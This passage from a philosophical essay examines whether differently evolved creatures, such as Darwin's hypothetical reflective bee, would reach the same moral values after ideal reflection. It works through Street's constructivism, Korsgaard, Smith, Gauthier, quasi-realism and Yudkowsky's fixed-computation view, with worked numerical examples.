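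In *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer apply this strategy to a problem raised by Sidgwick, who found it reasonable both to pursue one's own good and to give everyone's good equal weight, but could not show which should prevail when they conflicted. De Lazari-Radek and Singer hold that an intuition is most reliable if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers independently agree, and if evolution or some other process unrelated to truth does not plausibly explain it. Selection readily explains why we favour ourselves and our families. It less easily explains the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as our own, since acting on that belief would usually have left our ancestors with fewer offspring. They conclude that impartial benevolence passes this test and egoism does not.

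Guy Kahane objects in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that the test removes too much. Impartial benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally, but we can't apply it until we know what is good or bad for them. Utilitarians think that suffering is bad, and selection readily explains this belief, because animals that did not mind injury would soon have died. If an evolutionary origin discredits our partiality to our children, it should also discredit our belief that suffering is bad. If we can defend the belief about suffering in some other way, the same defense may work for partiality. A utilitarian might reply that we know suffering is bad simply from feeling it, but many parents are just as certain that they should put their own children first.

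The test would also give different results for different species. Selection would explain why an intelligent social insect was devoted to its colony, but would have trouble explaining a belief, reached after long reflection, that the insect had reason to pursue its own good. An insect that trusted only the intuitions selection could not explain might therefore give up benevolence and become an egoist. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also require independent agreement among careful thinkers, which might prevent this, but only if careful thinkers among the insects agreed with human ones.

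People who reject realism have less reason to apply the test, since they do not expect their attitudes to match an independent truth. They can consider each attitude separately, as Lillehammer recommends. A biological explanation of parental love is unlikely to make anyone think less of it. But people who learned that their bias against outsiders served ends they did not share might want to lose it. An intelligent bee who learned why she hated her brothers would have to ask whether anything else she cared about gave her a reason to stop hating them.

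## Whether differently evolved creatures would still disagree after reflection

An intelligent bee who questioned her hatred of her brothers could judge it only by her other attitudes. Whether she would come to agree with us depends on what those attitudes are and how reflection changes them. If a creature starts with attitudes *A* and reflects on the facts *F* by following a procedure *R*, its final attitudes are *R*(*A*, *F*). Creatures who reflect ideally all know the same facts, so if they reach different conclusions, they must differ in *A* or *R*.

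If *R* produces the same result from every *A*, all valuing creatures share one endpoint, and their evolutionary history makes no difference in the long run. But there may be several endpoints, as in the square-root example, where positive and negative numbers led to different roots. We would then need to know whether another species' starting point leads to the same endpoint as ours.

Some creatures might never reach a stable set of values through reflection. Imagine a bee who thinks that mercy outweighs the hive's welfare, that the hive's welfare outweighs loyalty to her sisters, and that loyalty outweighs mercy. She keeps a value only while she holds no other that outweighs it. If she accepts mercy, she has to give up the hive's welfare. Nothing she holds then outweighs loyalty, so she accepts it and gives up mercy. Without mercy, she accepts the hive's welfare again, gives up loyalty,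 and so returns to mercy. More time and information would not help her settle, and there would be no fact about what she would endorse in the end.

Differently evolved creatures could still come into conflict even if they reached the same values on reflection. A human and a bee might both conclude that everyone should put their own family first, and then fight over a meadow that both families need.

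### A human and a reflective bee

Suppose a human and a reflective bee both start by judging that surplus brothers must be killed and that suffering counts against an act. The human gives the judgement about killing a weight of 1 and the judgement about suffering a weight of 3, and the bee does the reverse. Both then learn that the brothers suffer when killed, and both follow the rule of dropping the lower-weighted judgement when two conflict. The human drops the judgement about killing, and the bee drops the one about suffering. They end with no judgement in common, although they differed only in their starting weights.

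The rule is crude, because suffering can count against an act without settling whether the act is right. A more careful bee could keep both judgements and weigh them. She might also ask what the killing is for, as Sidgwick expected a superior bee to do. Suppose she decides that the killing matters only because it saves honey for the winter, and notices that the hive could rear fewer drones instead. Let *p* be the share of that benefit this milder method would provide. If she and the human apply their old weights to the hive's welfare and to suffering, they value the options as follows.

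| Option | Bee (hive 3, suffering 1) | Human (hive 1, suffering 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the surplus drones | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Rear fewer drones | 3*p* | *p* |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The bee prefers the milder method if it secures more than two-thirds of the benefit (3*p* > 2), while the human prefers it however little it secures. In general, a bee who gives the hive's welfare a weight of *h* and suffering a weight of *s* prefers the milder method to killing when *p* > 1 − *s*/*h*. A bee with only a slight concern for her brothers can therefore become Sidgwick's bee, as long as the milder method works almost as well as killing. If she had no concern for them, she would prefer the milder method only if it worked better than killing.

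Sidgwick's bee does not have to share our values. In a year when rearing fewer drones secured only half the benefit, she would go back to killing and the human would not. Reflection would have to change her weights to bring her closer to us. Many accounts of idealized reflection require a creature to imagine the consequences of its acts vividly, and we could suppose each such effort doubles the weight of what it imagines. Under the original rule, a bee who twice imagined a drone dying of cold would raise the weight of suffering from 1 to 4 and give up the killing. But if she also twice imagined the hive starving, and each time this doubled the weight of her judgement about killing, she would reach the same conclusion as she did before imagining either.

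The outcome depends on the rule as well as on the weights, and it isn't obvious who should choose the rule. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) argues that Street's theory needs substantive normative assumptions, and choosing a rule for reflection seems to be one place where they would enter. If each creature uses its own rule, *R* varies with evolution too. Guardo imagines a believer, Shannon, who usually accepts what her evidence makes likely but thinks she should not do so when the conclusion would severely depress her. He uses her against Street's claim that constructivism itself follows from every creature's standpoint, since Shannon's standards would let her resist Street's argument for it. A bee with similar standards might refuse to draw conclusions about her brothers that distressed her. If we made her use our standards instead, we might get more agreement, but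 our choice of standards would have produced some of it.

### The case for divergence

Street claims that the content of a person's reasons is "a function of his or her particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points" (quoted in Walden 2018, *Practical Reason Not as Such*). This is the central claim of Humean constructivism. On this view, a creature must value something to have reasons, but valuing alone does not determine what it will value after reflection. If humans largely agree about their reasons, that is because they share a human nature, and a creature with a different nature need not agree with them.

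Street argues partly by elimination. According to the encyclopedia article *Constructivism in Metaethics*, she thinks we are forced into the Humean view because realism is untenable and the Kantian alternative fails. She also relies on examples of ideally coherent eccentrics, people with repugnant or bizarre values who have made no mistake by their own standards. The best known is the coherent Caligula, whose values would not change on reflection. The example comes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard and appears in Berker's objection.

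If such a Caligula is possible, not every possible valuer reaches the same endpoint. This does not show that evolved species would still disagree after reflection. Selection is unlikely to produce a species whose members want above all to torment one another, since such creatures would rear few young. A bee who cares only for her hive is a less extreme but more useful example, because we can see how selection might have produced her.

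Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man who cares about his pleasures and pains as most people do, except that he never cares about what he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows that the pain will be his and will hurt as much as on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference irrational, although the man has made no factual error. If Parfit is right, ideal reflection could correct even an attitude that conflicts with nothing else the person believes or wants.

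Street defended the man in a 2009 paper, and the philosopher Richard Chappell replied in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). As Chappell reports, Street first considers a man who starts to care about his Tuesday pain only when Tuesday begins, so on Monday he wants the operation and on Tuesday he tries to escape it. She then describes Indy, who avoids this conflict because he does not mind pain on Tuesdays even while he feels it. A strange evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle in which he becomes as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. It seems sensible for someone like this to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

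Chappell objects that Indy is not really indifferent to Tuesdays. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. He is responding to a change in his experience, so he values much the same thing as the rest of us. To test whether Indy cares about the day itself, Chappell offers him a choice. A machine could give him the complete experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by convincing him that it was Wednesday, or it could give him moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit supposed.

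This reply succeeds against Indy but not against every eccentric. Someone who consistently chose the machine on Tuesday would strike most of us as mad, but Chappell does not show that that person's attitudes would conflict, and Street could say that our reaction reflects human attitudes. The exchange does show that some apparent disagreements between species would disappear on closer inspection. Suppose the members of some species went numb whenever they moulted, and so never worried about injuries they would suffer during a moult. Their attitude to the future would seem strange, but people worry less about surgery under anaesthetic for the same reason.

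Other Humeans try to limit the divergence. James Lenman thinks that anyone who deliberates at all must integrate her commitments over time, and must do so within a community that deliberates together. A Caligula would not survive this process, although his failure would be political rather than a flaw in his reasoning. Julia Driver argues that some reasons apply to all social beings because they have to make themselves intelligible to one another. Both proposals would bring more creatures into agreement, but a honeybee is already a social being. She could deliberate with her sisters and be intelligible to them while they all ignored the drones' views. Carla Bagnoli, who defends the Kantian side, objects that Humeans of this kind recognise that some ethical judgements carry a claim to universal authority, but that their theory cannot fully justify the claim. This is a fair objection to the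 theory, but it is not evidence that a bee would come to accept those judgements.

Walden suggests that creatures may reason differently even if their evaluative attitudes are alike. His example is Igor, who waits patiently in a museum queue without weighing the advantages of pushing in, because he has absorbed a norm that keeps the option from occurring to him as a serious possibility. Walden compares such norms to grammar, which shapes what we say without determining it, and he thinks our bodies influence our reasoning in a similar way. An intelligent bee would have a different body and different norms. Ideal reflection should make her aware of hidden options, but she could still disagree with us about which ones deserved serious thought.

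### Korsgaard and the value of humanity

Kantian constructivists think reflection can do much more to overcome a creature's starting point. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard begins from our ability to step back from a desire and ask whether it gives us a reason to act. To answer, we rely on practical identities, the descriptions under which we value ourselves. *Constructivism in Metaethics* gives the example of Camille, who values herself as an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover, and so has special obligations to her pupils, compatriots and friends. Camille could give up any one of these identities, but if she gave up all of them she would have no reason to do anything.

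Korsgaard argues that Camille needs identities because she is a reflective being who cannot act without reasons. These identities get their authority from her humanity, by which Korsgaard means her capacity for rational choice. If Camille values anything, she must therefore value this capacity. Korsgaard then argues that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so Camille must value it in others too.

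A reflective bee would have humanity in this sense, and so might her brothers. If the argument works, she would reach the same basic principle as Camille from almost any starting point, and her identity as a worker could not justify killing her brothers, just as Korsgaard thinks a mafioso's identity cannot justify his crimes. But if her brothers could feel but not reflect, she could value humanity wherever she found it and still leave them to starve. Korsgaard believes that we have duties to other animals, but she needs further argument to establish them.

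Critics have attacked the step from valuing things to valuing the capacity that makes them valuable, because one thing can give another its value without having value of the same kind. A banknote has value because people are willing to accept it, but their willingness isn't worth any money. Korsgaard replies that some principles are constitutive of agency, just as providing shelter is part of what makes something a house, so a creature that ignored them altogether would not be acting.

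Street makes the most serious objection to Korsgaard's argument in *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012). She asks what it means to say that every agent *must* value humanity. If it means that agents have a reason to do so whatever their attitudes are, Korsgaard has assumed the kind of realism she set out to replace. If valuing humanity is only part of the definition of an agent, as having children is part of the definition of a parent, the claim gives nobody a reason to do anything. A bee who did not value humanity might not count as an agent, but that would give her no reason to stop driving out her brothers.

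Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that whatever an agent wants, she needs to be alive and free enough to pursue it. Even someone who plans to kill himself has to live until he does it. Nearly all creatures who reflected would therefore find some reason to value their own survival and freedom, although a bee who valued her life only for the hive's sake would give it up when her death helped the hive. Gewirth also thought that an agent must claim a right to survival and freedom because she is an agent, and must then grant the same right to every other agent. But the bee can accept that she needs her freedom without claiming a right to it.

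Onora O'Neill's version of Kantian constructivism starts from the problem of how agents who depend on one another can reason together when neither instinct nor law already coordinates their conduct. They can do so only if they use principles that all of them could follow, and O'Neill argues that they cannot coherently adopt a principle that destroys some members' ability to act. Ordinary bees don't face this problem because instinct coordinates them, but bees who had begun to question their instincts would, as would humans and bees who had to live together. These creatures would still have to decide whose reasoning counted, and a worker might see no need to reason with a drone.

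### What fully rational creatures would want

Michael Smith makes convergence part of what it means to have a reason. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he holds that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. This resembles Railton's account of a person's good, but Smith adds that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. When one person says that there is a reason to help a stranger and another denies it, they seem to contradict each other. Smith thinks they could not if each were talking only about what his own idealized self would want. He admits that fully rational people might not converge, in which case there would be no such reasons.

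Smith also explains how reflection could change even our most basic desires. A person with many specific desires may find that a more general desire would unify and make sense of them. Once she acquires it, she may gain new specific desires and lose old ones. For example, a bee might want her queen, her sisters and herself to be warm. If she came to want every bee in the hive to be warm, this would unify her desires, and she would also want her brothers to be warm.

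She could unify them just as well by wanting every useful member of the hive to be warm, which in autumn would exclude her brothers. Her initial desires are consistent with both generalisations, just as many curves can pass through the same three points. Which generalisation seems more natural to her may depend on what selection has made salient. So requiring creatures to unify their desires doesn't always lead them to the same values. Smith is also optimistic because moral argument often produces agreement, but the people who came to agree were all human. In later work he tried to derive desires to help others and not to interfere with them from the nature of agency. He would then no longer need evidence from humans, but he would have to answer Street's question about what an agent "must" do.

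David Lewis accepted a similar account of value without expecting every possible valuer to agree. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. What counts as a value therefore depends on who "we" are. Lewis suggested that someone who calls a thing valuable makes many claims at once and waits to see which are true. These might range from the most modest claim, that the speaker is disposed to value it, to the boldest, that all human beings are.

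Lewis's view suits our uncertainty about other species better than Smith's does. We may be fairly confident that most humans would come to value friendship if they were fully acquainted with it, less confident that an intelligent chimpanzee would, and quite unsure about a bee. On Lewis's view, we could keep the modest claim about humans if the bolder claims about other species failed. Smith would reply that the modest claim is too weak, because people who argue about value think that one of them is wrong. They may well think so, but it does not follow that further argument would lead them to agree.

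### Agreement for mutual advantage

Creatures with different values can still bargain with each other. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that rational people who care only about their own aims, even if they share none, would accept limits on how they pursue them, because each would do better if everyone accepted the limits. He also thought it rational to become someone who keeps such agreements with others who do the same, provided people can usually tell who will keep them.

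Suppose humans dislike the expulsion of drones, and feeding the drones through the winter would use up two jars of a hive's honey. The humans offer the bees sugar equivalent to three jars of honey to keep the drones alive. The bees accept because they come out one jar ahead, and they would drive the drones out if the sugar stopped arriving. An observer who saw only their behavior might wrongly conclude that they had come to care about drones.

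Such an agreement can align the parties' conduct without aligning their values, and it depends on what each can offer or threaten. The humans protect the drones because they happen to care about them, while the drones have nothing to bargain with in autumn. Gauthier accepted that animals and others who cannot take part in mutual benefit fall outside a morality based on it. Bees who had kept their brothers for many winters might grow fond of them, as Darwin's account of habit would suggest, but then habit and sympathy would have changed their values.

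Even so, agreement on conduct may matter a great deal. Two species that would never reach the same values through reflection could live together peacefully for as long as both gained from it.

### Pain as a shared starting point

Creatures with values would converge more easily if they all started with something in common. The most plausible candidate is an aversion to pain, since almost any animal species would have evolved to mind injury. A human and a bee who disagreed about whether to kill their brothers might still agree that agony is bad, and reflection could build on that agreement.

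Many realists go further and hold that pain is bad whatever anyone's attitude to it. Street answers them with the Pain Dilemma. She limits it to the claim that a person's own pain gives that person a reason to avoid, lessen or stop it, because she thinks this is the realist's strongest case. The dilemma depends on her proposed definition of pain, under which a sensation is a pain only if the creature that has it unreflectively takes it to count in favour of doing whatever would avoid, lessen or stop it. The word refers to the sensation, but the creature's reaction is part of what makes it a pain, just as Juliet's love makes Romeo her beloved. We can seldom separate the sensation from the reaction in our own experience, but after certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they have the same sensation as before and that it no longer bothers them.

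A realist who rejects the definition has to allow that someone could enjoy pain. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to like the sensation. He might see losing it as a slight reason not to let his leg heal, though he would let it heal anyway because he needs to walk. It seems implausible that the sensation still gives him a reason to stop it. And if creatures could just as well have enjoyed such sensations, we need to explain why almost none do. Selection explains this easily without assuming that the sensations are bad, so the realist faces the Darwinian dilemma again.

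If the realist accepts the definition, pain is bad only because creatures unreflectively take the sensation to be bad. Its badness then depends on an evaluative attitude, which is what the realist wanted to deny.

This is a difficulty for realism, but it supports convergence. On Street's definition, any creature that feels pain has a negative attitude towards it, so all species that feel pain share that attitude. It also follows that Indy feels no pain on Tuesdays, which supports Chappell's reading of him. However, the definition covers only an unreflective reaction. Depending on its other values, a creature might overrule that reaction after reflection, as an ascetic does who welcomes pain as a discipline.

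There is a larger gap between judging that my own pain matters and judging that yours does. The bee in the worked example began with the judgement that suffering counts against an act, whoever suffers. Pain alone would lead her to judge only that *her* suffering counts against an act. That judgement does not conflict with killing her brothers, so the rule would not require her to drop any judgement. She could even universalise it, and accept that every creature has a reason to avoid its own pain, without thinking that her brothers' pain gave her any reason to spare them.

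Some philosophers think that reflection would lead differently evolved creatures to agree. A reflective bee's pain seems bad to her because of how it feels, and her brother's pain may feel just the same, so it seems arbitrary for her to care about only her own. But she can reply that one of the pains is hers. Philosophers dispute whether that difference matters, and Sidgwick could not settle the question. Most humans don't need an argument to care about others' pain, since they already wince at other people's injuries. That sympathy comes from our evolutionary history, and another species might feel it for different creatures or not at all.

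Street herself has since explored one way that agents' values might converge. According to *Constructivism in Metaethics*, she suggested in 2016 that ethics could be objective if every agent faced the same problem and morality were the best solution to it. The problem she proposes is that anyone who becomes attached to things must expect to lose them. Drawing on Buddhist thought, she argues that agents can escape this vulnerability by identifying with a standpoint of pure awareness that belongs to nobody in particular. The resulting ethics is based on compassion and does not need concepts such as obligation.

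The proposal deserves attention because it comes from the leading defender of contingency, but it requires every creature to see loss as a problem to solve and to prefer this solution to the alternatives. A bee attached only to her hive might think she would lose more than she gained by adopting the standpoint of pure awareness, since she would have to stop seeing the world as a member of the hive. Critics similarly worry that humans may feel alienated from a standpoint so unlike that of a particular person with friends and projects.

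### The widening of human concern

Over the last few centuries, many people have come to show more moral concern for slaves, foreigners, women and animals than their ancestors did. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that societies have converged on liberal values, and that the best explanation is that people have recognised those values as objectively correct. If so, an intelligent bee might eventually recognise them too.

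Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, offers a rival explanation for convergence on liberalism. Many people have adopted liberal values because it was in their interest. Societies also suppress violence better as they grow richer, and people who live in safety and comfort empathise more readily with others. Cofnas argues that neither process detects moral truths, and concludes that the convergence does not by itself support either realism or anti-realism.

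His explanation matters to the question of convergence even if one has no interest in realism. If self-interest and prosperity produced much of the change, the change is weaker evidence about the effects of reflection than it seems. Self-interest has a harder time explaining campaigns for better treatment of pigs, since the campaigners gain nothing from the pigs and many of them changed their minds after reading an argument. This suggests that reflection can lead human beings far from the loyalties they started with.

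But all these people started with human sympathies, so they count as a single case, like the societies in Curry's survey. Similarly, someone who started the square-root method only from positive numbers would always get the same answer, and might wrongly conclude that every starting number leads to it.

People seem to have extended moral concern most readily to animals whose faces and cries resemble ours, and much less readily to insects, even though they kill insects in enormous numbers. Some of this difference may be justified, because we know less about whether insects can suffer. But if species tend to extend concern to animals that resemble them, one with a different body and different sympathies could extend its concern for as long as we have and come to care about different creatures.

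## What disagreement with such creatures would show about our own values

Suppose an intelligent bee reflected for as long as anyone could ask and still thought it right to kill her brothers. A realist would conclude that at least one of us was mistaken. An anti-realist does not believe in an independent truth that either of us could have missed, so she may seem to face the conclusion that appalled Cobbe, that killing brothers would have been right if we had evolved like bees. Whether she must accept it depends on whose attitudes she uses to judge the bees.

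### Judging the bees by their attitudes or by ours

Killing brothers in the bees' world is right if someone judges it by the attitudes that the bees would hold after reflection, and wrong if she judges it by the attitudes that we would hold. The two verdicts are compatible, just as a fight between gladiators could be lawful under Roman law and unlawful under ours. But when someone calls a fight lawful, we usually know which legal system she has in mind, whereas we can't tell from the word "right" whose attitudes she is judging by.

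We can judge the bees by our own attitudes and still take their circumstances into account. If drones felt nothing and had no wish to live, we might not condemn killing them. We might also care how much the sisters would suffer if someone stopped them. The sisters' approval of the killing would matter only as far as we cared about that approval.

In Street's constructivism, an agent's reasons depend on what that agent values, so a bee's reasons depend on the bee's own attitudes. Schwartz and Velasco (2018) try to state this view more exactly in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, using Street's example of a woman who cares above all about counting blades of grass. Suppose she correctly believes that she needs a calculator to do it. In every possible situation where her beliefs are true and she carries out her plan, she buys a calculator. Her attitudes therefore entail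 buying one, and on their account this is what "she ought to buy one" means, even if she never works it out. Similarly, if a bee plans above all to get her hive through the winter and correctly believes that this requires killing the drones, she ought to kill them.

A human who accepts this need not approve of the killing. As Schwartz and Velasco explain, a constructivist who says what someone ought to do makes a claim about what that person's attitudes entail, without judging the act. A chess commentator can likewise say that Black ought to sacrifice the queen while hoping that White wins. The human can add that she herself has every reason to rescue the drones.

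It is less clear why the bee's attitudes should settle what the bee has reason to do. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout, argues that this part of Street's view rests on a normative assumption, although Street denies making one. Suppose I judge that the bee has conclusive reason to save her brothers, and that feeding them is the only way. Judging that she has a reason to feed them then fits my other judgements about reasons, but that doesn't show that she has one. If the *bee* judged that she had conclusive reason to save them, Street would conclude that she had a reason to feed them. According to the handout, the meaning of "valuing" does not explain why a creature's judgements determine its own reasons and nobody else's. If this is correct, an anti-realist who judges the bees by our attitudes is making a different normative assumption from Street's, but she is not misusing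 the concept of value.

### Two communities and two senses of "good"

Rigidification is one way to make our attitudes the standard for every world we describe. Street explains it by imagining that our attitudes pick out certain natural facts, N, as good, while another community's attitudes pick out different facts, M. For the human and the bee, N might include the relief of suffering and M the survival of the hive.

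An anti-realist who rigidifies says that the good would still have been N even if we had had the bees' attitudes. A realist could say the same, but she would explain it by saying that goodness is N whatever anyone's attitudes are.

The case of Ann shows why Street thinks rigidification falls short of realism. On Railton's account, Ann's good depends on what she would want for herself with full information. Suppose she wants a long life and saves for her old age, but then changes so much that she would no longer want this, even with full information. Before the change, she could rigidify and say that a long life would be good for her even if she stopped wanting it. This seems sensible, especially if she fears becoming depressed. But after the change she could rigidify again and say that a long life would not have been good for her even when she wanted it. Each claim is true in the sense that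 Ann gives "good" when she makes it, but neither settles whether she should spend the savings.

The bees can rigidify too, using their own actual attitudes to fix what their moral terms refer to, so the two communities are in the same position. We and the bees would then be talking past each other, like two people in different places on the telephone, one saying that it is raining here and the other that it isn't. Street assumes that each community has correctly identified the facts its attitudes pick out, but a bee could be wrong by her own standard if, for instance, killing the drones did nothing for the hive.

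The philosopher Timothy Williamson has defended realism against this example. According to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), he answers that both communities may still be stating truths that do not depend on anyone's mind. Killing a drone causes suffering and saves honey, whatever anyone thinks. He adds that one community's word may pick out a more natural property than the other's, roughly one that marks a less arbitrary division in the world, as "gold" does compared with "gold or cheese".

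The *Comments* accept this point but argue that it leaves the real problem, which is how to act. For any sense of "ought", we can define a rival sense and ask which of the two to follow. A human and a bee could agree on every fact about the properties N and M, including which is more natural, and still have to decide whether to feed the drones. The bee could ask why she should prefer the more natural property to the one she cares about.

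### The quasi-realist answer

Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard offer another way to deny that killing brothers would have been right. Both are expressivists: they think that calling an act wrong mainly expresses an attitude towards it, such as disapproval or a plan to avoid it. They try to show that expressivists can still say most of the things that seemed to require realism, including that some acts would be wrong even if everybody approved of them. Blackburn calls this project quasi-realism.

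When Blackburn says that kicking dogs for fun would be wrong even if we all thought it was fine, he is imagining a world of people who enjoy it and disapproving of what they do there. He judges them by the attitudes he has now, the only ones he has. Gibbard makes the same point about plans. I can plan for a situation in which I would have different plans, as when I give a friend my car keys before a party because I expect to want to drive home after drinking. On this reading, "killing brothers would still be wrong if we had evolved like bees" is a moral judgement about that world, and anyone who disapproves of the killing there can sincerely make it.

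Quasi-realism also explains better than rigidification why we and the bees seem to disagree. If "wrong" merely described N when we used it and M when the bees did, we would not be contradicting each other. For an expressivist, the human is against killing the drones and the bee is for it, and these attitudes conflict because the drones cannot be both killed and spared. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues that realists who reduce normative properties to other properties can respond in the same way when critics object that, on their view, two conflicting judgements could both be true. He suggests that the remaining difference between these realists and expressivists is unimportant.

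Street replied to the quasi-realists in 2011, in *Mind-Independence Without the Mystery*. People with different moral standards can agree that there are moral truths which would hold whatever they thought. She asks how natural selection was related to those truths. If quasi-realists mean what realists mean by independence, they face the Darwinian dilemma too, and can explain no better than realists how we could have evolved to recognise such truths. If they mean something weaker, their view lacks the independence they claimed for it.

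Blackburn answers that we can judge what evolution has done to our values only by using some of them. He is sure that happiness is better than misery, and evolution helped to make him value happiness, so in this case it pushed him towards a truth. He thinks Street goes from the fact that we could be wrong about any particular value to the suspicion that we might be wrong about all of them, as sceptics once went from noticing occasional illusions to doubting the whole physical world. He also argues that her own view is open to the same attack, since she allows that an act can be wrong even if we think it right. This argument is weaker, because Street allows only for mistakes that our own further reflection would correct.

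An intelligent bee could also be a quasi-realist. She could imagine having evolved as a human and feeding her brothers all winter while the hive went hungry, and judge that this would still have been wrong. Blackburn would say she was mistaken, and he is entitled to, because he disapproves of what she favours. Quasi-realism therefore lets an anti-realist reject the conclusion Cobbe dreaded without contradicting herself. It would not have satisfied Cobbe, who wanted the bee to have failed to meet some standard beyond our disapproval. *Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence* (2022) argues that most people understand independence as Cobbe did, as a claim about the nature of morality. If so, quasi-realists must either say that most theorists have made an obvious mistake or give a contrived explanation of why ordinary speakers misunderstand their own words.

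### Yudkowsky's fixed computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, proposed a related view in a series of essays in 2008, that "right" refers to a fixed computation. On this view, when I ask what is right, I am asking one particular question about happiness, freedom, fairness and much else, which is too complicated for me to write out in full. My brain tries to answer it and sometimes fails. If someone gave me a pill that made me want to commit murder, I would start asking a different question, but the answer to the old one would not change. Similarly, 2 + 3 would still be 5 if we rewired a calculator to show 6.

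Yudkowsky imagined a species that cares only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size, which turns out to be any prime number. He thought these creatures would not disagree with us about what is right, because they would be asking a different question. We can see which position this resembles by imagining that, after reflection, humans condemn killing brothers and the bees favour it.

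| View | Would killing brothers have been right if we had evolved like bees? | Do the human and the bee contradict each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Only if the independent truth favours it | Yes |
| Street's constructivism | The bees would have had reason to do it | No |
| Rigidified anti-realism | No | No |
| Quasi-realism | No | Yes, because their attitudes conflict |
| Yudkowsky's fixed computation | No | No |

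Yudkowsky's view is closest to rigidified anti-realism, although he would stress that an act is right because of the happiness or fairness it brings about, not because we approve of these things. Street's objection that the two communities talk past each other fits Yudkowsky's pebble-sorters well, but he does not think it counts against his view. He thinks we should go on caring about our own question because it is about happiness and fairness, whereas the pebble-sorters' question is about heaps of pebbles.

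### Contingency without arbitrariness

Someone who accepts all this may still be uneasy that she cares about fairness only because her ancestors were apes rather than insects, and wonder whether to go on caring about it as much. A realist might treat a bee's disagreement as evidence that humans have missed the truth. An anti-realist cannot, but she might still learn something about her own values by talking with the bee. For example, it might point out that two of her values conflict, or describe a consequence she had overlooked.

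In *Coming to Terms with Contingency*, Street accepts that morality binds us only through the particular values we have. On her view, nothing was ever valuable in a deeper way, so discovering that our values are contingent does not show that they are worth less than real ones.

Contingent values need not be arbitrary, if "arbitrary" means that we have no reason to hold them. Two women may be friends only because a teacher once seated them next to each other. Neither had a reason to befriend that girl rather than the one across the aisle, but after thirty years each has many reasons to be loyal to the other. These reasons come from within the friendship and would not motivate a stranger, but they are still reasons, and it would be odd for either woman to care less about the other after remembering how they met.

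*Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value* (Maclure 2020) makes a similar case for values that arose from human history as well as evolution. Maclure compares them to money and law, which exist only because of what people believe and do, yet do not disappear when one person stops believing in them. Nobody can make the rest of us give up the principle of equal human dignity just by rejecting it. Maclure finds it hard to imagine a society like ours abandoning it except through force.

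But a value can be hard to dislodge even if we should not keep it. Belief in the natural superiority of nobles also survived many people's objections, and in Darwin's hive nobody would think of interfering with the killing. Maclure therefore relies on reflective equilibrium to criticise values. To decide whether doctors may help patients to die, for example, he would consider what we already think about a patient's right to refuse life-saving treatment and about sedating the dying to relieve their pain. The bees could use the same method and still endorse the killing.

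### Caring less about accidental values

Some people will still feel that knowing where their values came from should make them less confident in those values or lead them to give them less weight. For an anti-realist, confidence in a value is confidence that it would survive her own reflection. If she is fairly sure that she would still care about fairness after reflecting, learning that bees would not gives her little reason to become less sure, since they start from different attitudes.

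The fact that I care about fairness because of an accident doesn't by itself imply anything about how much I *should* care about it. To conclude that I should give it less weight, I also need the premise that accidental values deserve less weight, which is itself an evaluative judgement. As Street argues, we can assess some of our values only by relying on other values we hold, so this premise has to come from my existing attitudes. If I hold it because humans evolved to dislike unfair advantages, it is accidental too, and by its own standard I should give it less weight.

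Accepting the premise may not change what I do. In the earlier example, the human gave the hive's welfare a weight of 1 and suffering a weight of 3, so killing the drones had a value of 1 − 3 = −2 and rearing fewer of them had a value of *p*, the share of the benefit it would secure. Suppose she halves both weights because both values are products of evolution. Killing the drones is now worth 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 and rearing fewer is worth 0.5*p*, so she ranks the options as before. To change her decision, she would have to discount some values more than others, and she would need a reason for choosing those.

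People sometimes have a reason to give up an attitude when they learn that it is contingent. A woman may realise that she despises a neighbouring people only because she was born on one side of a border. She already believes that birthplace is no ground for contempt, so she tries to lose the attitude. She may also realise that she loves her daughter more than other children only because the girl happens to be hers, and see nothing to correct. Both attitudes are contingent, but only the first conflicts with something else she values.

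If a parent came to think that her love for her own child was unfair to other children, she would have to decide which attitude to revise. According to *Applications in Metaethics*, Street holds that the more deeply held judgement prevails, and that a judgement's depth depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to her other judgements. In the handout's example, Beth is equally sure that she should eat a bowl of chilli and that she should live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chilli contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Her concern for her life is presumably deeper, so she has no conclusive reason to eat the chilli. By the same rule, most parents would keep their partiality and revise their idea of fairness, while someone committed above all to impartiality might do the opposite.

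### Giving weight to what other creatures would value

A more generous response would be to give some weight to what other creatures would value, to avoid privileging one's own species. Let *q* be the weight the human gives to the bee's values, with 1 − *q* left for her own. The bee's weights were 3 for the hive and 1 for suffering, so the combined weights are 1 + 2*q* for the hive and 3 − 2*q* for suffering. Killing the drones is now worth 4*q* − 2, which is better than doing nothing if *q* is more than 1/2.

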